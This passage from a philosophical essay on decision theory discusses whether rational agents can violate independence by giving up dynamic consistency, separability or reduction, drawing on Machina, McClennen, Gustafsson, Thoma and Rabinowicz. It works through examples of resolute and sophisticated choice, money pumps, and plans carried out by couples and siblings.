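Anyone with complete preferences who rejects independence has to reject at least one of the three principles. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina rejects separability, as McClennen does, while others reject a different principle.

| | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility theorists** | Keep | Keep | Keep |
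| **Sophisticated choosers who violate independence** | Give up | Keep | Keep |
| **Machina and McClennen** | Keep | Give up | Keep |
| **Bradley and Stefánsson, on ambiguity** | Keep | Keep | Give up |

Theorists of ambiguity divide in much the same way. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) proposes an updating rule that sometimes violates dynamic consistency. It contrasts this rule with those of Hanany and Klibanoff, which preserve dynamic consistency but let people's updated beliefs depend on the decision they face.

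Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defends the orthodox position by appealing to regret that people can foresee, as opposed to regret about bad luck. In an example he borrows from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because another $93.85 seems trifling. He then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that people can avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if their preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle.

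In this proof, completeness follows almost directly from how Hammond defines preference. He counts A as at least as good as B for someone if they may choose A when only A and B are available. Since they have to choose something, they may choose at least one of the two. Laura may choose either holiday, so Hammond would have to call her indifferent between them. She may also choose either holiday when the scuba trip comes with $50, but she prefers that trip with the money to the same trip without it. He would therefore fault her for violating transitivity.

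A sophisticated chooser can deny that Olivia made a mistake by arguing that a better plan was never available to her, since Peter would have sold the ticket. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) attributes this view to Seidenfeld. It describes Olivia's position fairly, but the better plan was unavailable only because of a preference that she and Peter share.

Machina's choosers would keep the ticket. At each node, they look back at the whole tree and consider what prospect each option would have given them at the start. Even after green, Peter would compare a 1/3 chance of $3 million with a 2/3 chance of $1 million, and refuse to sell. Machina thinks a risk that someone has run is used up, like a meal they have eaten, but can still affect what they want next.

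Cubitt and colleagues tested whether people look back in this way. They offered one group a choice between £8 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £14. Two other groups got the same choice only if they first survived a risk. Each person in one group picked one square from eight, six of which would end the game. Each person in the other picked six squares from eight, only one of which would end it. The chance of surviving was 1/4 in both groups.

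Viewed from the start, the options were a 1/4 chance of £8 and a 1/5 chance of £14. Many people prefer the £14 gamble in that comparison but prefer the £8 when it is certain, so on Machina's account the survivors would be expected to gamble more often than the first group. Research on mood suggested the opposite, that people who feel lucky would avoid further risk, especially after six lucky picks. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that the earlier risks made any difference. This counts against Machina's account as a description of what people do, but it doesn't settle whether it would be irrational to take past risks into account.

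### The mother with one treat

Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. She tosses the coin and it lands heads, so Abigail should have the treat. Benjamin might point out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, and ask her to toss again. Most people think she should refuse.

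If separability applied here, Benjamin would seem to be right, because the mother again has one treat, two children and a coin, and she would toss if this were the whole tree. She gives the treat to Abigail because of something that has already happened. If it is reasonable for her to consider the past, it may be reasonable for Peter too.

Gustafsson answers that the example leaves out part of the outcome. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once the tree includes this difference, the mother can satisfy separability and still refuse to toss again.

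Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again only when the first toss favours Abigail, Abigail's chance of the treat is 1/4 and Benjamin's is 3/4. They also discuss a harder case with three people. You can give all of something to the first person, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets it, in which case a small part is lost. You might prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, you could still avoid the loss by ignoring the result and giving the whole thing to the first person. Bradley and Stefánsson think this would destroy a benefit to the other two, because having a chance was itself good for them.

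Suppose the mother tosses the coin and then has to leave, so the father hands out the treat. If he cares about fairness as she does, he has a good reason to carry out her plan, because the plan helped make the toss fair.

Olivia and Peter have no such reason to keep their ticket, because they care only about their bank balance and nobody gets a fairer chance if Peter refuses to sell. The mother's case shows that history can matter to people who care about it, but Machina needs it to matter even to people like Olivia and Peter.

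### How a resolute person could stick to a plan

Resolute choosers follow the plan they have adopted even where they would have chosen otherwise without it. When the dean asks the candidate for $20 to go away, a resolute family would plan to refuse every offer and keep contract A for free. The brother would then have to refuse C at the last offer, although he prefers C to A. Gustafsson examines several accounts of how he could do this and rejects them all. (One of them, the Conservative Approach, doesn't apply here because it lets people abandon a plan whenever they prefer to.)

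The brother could act against his own preference, which David Gauthier and Lara Buchak think a rational person may sometimes do. Gustafsson objects that the brother's preference already reflects everything he cares about, so the brother would be choosing what he thinks is worse overall.

Thoma (2017) explains Gauthier's reply in *Advice for the Steady* using an example from David Hume. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The first farmer's field ripens first, and the second will help him only if he expects help in return, so the first promises to help. When the second field ripens, the first farmer would rather stay at home. Gauthier thinks he should ask how he would have done if he had never promised. He would have harvested alone, which is worse for him than getting help and returning it, so he should keep his word.

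By the same test, the brother should refuse C, because without a plan the family would have ended up with A⁻, which is worse than A. Gustafsson answers that A⁻ is no longer possible when the brother chooses, and that the brother prefers C to A. The argument for keeping to the plan is also weaker for the siblings than for the farmers. If the first farmer stays at home, the second loses help that he still wants, but nobody in the family minds if the brother takes C, since they all prefer it to A.

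Gustafsson finds another possibility in McClennen's work, which is that people change their preferences when they adopt a plan, so that the brother comes to prefer A to C. Gustafsson replies that if people have to give up cyclic preferences to keep their money, the money-pump argument has succeeded.

Thoma suggests a way to resist this conclusion. She thinks people's preferences between outcomes summarise more basic desires, and that more than one ranking may summarise them equally well. Someone could then change their ranking briefly, while the dean is in the room, and keep their cyclic preferences the rest of the time. She argues that only people who want stable dispositions to choose have a reason not to do this. But the candidate would also need the brother to change his ranking, which the candidate can't do for him.

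Adopting a plan might instead make people unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this an implausible account of ability and cites McClennen in support. He adds that if adopting a plan did remove later options, it would be an extra option at the start, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The original tree doesn't contain that option, and if it were added, it might cost more than the dean's fee.

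McClennen also considers people who have a second-order preference for being steadfast but whose preferences about the contracts stay the same. Gustafsson objects that if this preference affects what the brother chooses, it belongs in his overall ranking of outcomes. McClennen and Machina can accept this and describe the outcomes more finely, so that the brother could prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it". Gustafsson then objects that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it.

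The best reply is that plans often do more than record a decision. The mother's plan gave Benjamin a fair chance, and other plans lead people to rely on them. But the brother's plan only recorded a decision, so it gives him no reason to refuse C if he cares only about rank and money.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* defends people like Olivia and Peter with a dilemma. If they value prospects for their own sake, selling after green serves what they value at that point, and nobody has shown it to be irrational. If they value prospects only as a means to good outcomes, their preference for selling has no special authority, and they may keep the ticket. This is a good defence of one person who makes both choices. But in the second case it permits Peter to keep the ticket without requiring him to, so Olivia is in the same position as Laura was with Mark. She can't be sure what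 he will do, and might reasonably pay the dealer.

### Cooperation between time-slices

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen thinks people should follow a plan when it is a reasonable compromise between their earlier and later selves that benefits all of those selves. McClennen doesn't think that adopting a plan is enough to oblige anyone to follow it.

Thoma illustrates this with someone who wants to watch one TV episode during a coffee break. They would rather watch none than two, because two would leave them no time to finish their work. But after one episode, they will want another. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and watches none. Yet both before and after the first episode, they prefer watching one to watching none, so both their earlier and later selves would do better than watching none if the later self stopped after one.

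Olivia and Peter also pass this test. If Peter refuses to sell, they keep the ticket without paying the dealer. They prefer this, both before the spin and after green, to keeping the ticket and paying $1,000. The siblings would likewise prefer A to A⁻ at every stage.

Thoma doubts that time-slices can cooperate like this. If they are separate agents, the later one had no part in the plan. It is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. It might be nice to return the favour, but a farmer who doesn't care about being nice isn't irrational if he refuses. If the time-slices are instead one agent whose preferences have changed, the new preferences replace the old ones. Likewise, if the second farmer came to dislike the first and wanted to harvest alone, it would be bizarre for the first to insist on helping him.

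Separate people can avoid the first of these problems more easily than time-slices can. Olivia and Peter are both there before the spin, so they can make a plan together, and Peter can regard it as his own. But the second problem remains, because after green comes up, Olivia wants to sell too. If Peter phoned to ask whether to stick to their plan, she would tell him not to.

### The price of deciding piecemeal

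An exploiter can profit only from people who decide about each offer separately, whom Rabinowicz calls "disunified" in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. They can lose money even when all the offers come at once. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and someone gives each of them a probability of 1/2 but gives "A or B" a probability of only 3/4. They will pay $10 for a ticket that pays $20 if A is true, and $10 for one that pays $20 if B is true. They will also sell, for $15, a ticket that pays $20 if either is true. Whatever happens, they lose $5. If they considered the three deals together, they would see this and refuse at least one of them.

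Rabinowicz concludes that such arguments support only the conditional advice that your beliefs and preferences had better be consistent if you want to be able to decide piecemeal. He thinks the advice matters more when the offers come at different times, because a single decision about the future is harder to make and to keep to. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds almost the opposite view, that only arguments about simultaneous offers are valid. Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that transitive preferences have a strong claim to be rationally required, but thinks this needs another kind of argument.

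Groups often have several people precisely so that each can make some of the decisions. Frank could safely leave the violin to Grace and Henry because of their shared preferences and beliefs. Olivia can't safely leave the ticket with Peter, so the couple must either decide everything together or pay someone to limit his options.

A single decision would also save the siblings with cyclic preferences from paying the dean, but they would all prefer some other plan to whichever one they chose.

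### Carrying out another person's plan

Suppose Olivia goes out before the spin and leaves Peter a note asking him to keep the ticket if the wheel stops on green. He shares all her values. Does that give him a reason to do as she asks?

Sharing someone's values gives you a reason to do what serves those values best. When Frank plans for Grace to send an Italian violin to auction, she has a reason to do it, but she would have the same reason without his plan. His plan could still be useful evidence if he had learnt something about the violin that she didn't know. Plans can also help people coordinate. If Iris leaves Jack a note saying that she will press High, and he believes her, he should press High too.

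None of this applies to Peter, who already knows everything Olivia knew and has nothing left to coordinate. Their shared values now favour selling, and Olivia would agree if she knew about the green, so sharing her values gives Peter a reason to ignore her note.

Olivia could bind Peter, for example by leaving the ticket with a lawyer instructed not to release it until after the coin toss. This works whatever Peter wants and whatever he thinks about plans, because he can no longer sell. Binding may cost money, and the dealer's $1,000 offer was an expensive way to do it.

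Or Peter could promise Olivia to keep the ticket. He could still sell it, so the promise helps only if he cares about keeping his word. If he does, a full description of the outcome has to include whether he kept his word. But someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, and after green, Olivia would want to release Peter. An ordinary promise would be more useful to Anna, who would still want Ben to refuse the other painting when the dealer came. A promise can therefore be more reliable when it is made to someone who wants different things. Peter might do better to make his promise to his careful brother-in-law, who would hold him to it.

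In a joint decision, Olivia and Peter would settle the whole plan before the spin. If they signed an instruction that took effect at once, it would bind them both. If they only agreed on what Peter should do later, he would still face the choice then. Unlike Thoma's later time-slice, he couldn't complain that someone else had made the plan for him. But he would have made it before he knew about the green, and Hedden would add that he can now decide only what to do now.

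An agreement of this kind is enough for Iris and Jack, and probably for Laura and Mark, because none of them would come to prefer breaking it. Olivia and Peter would both come to prefer breaking theirs, so it would hold only if they valued keeping agreements for its own sake.
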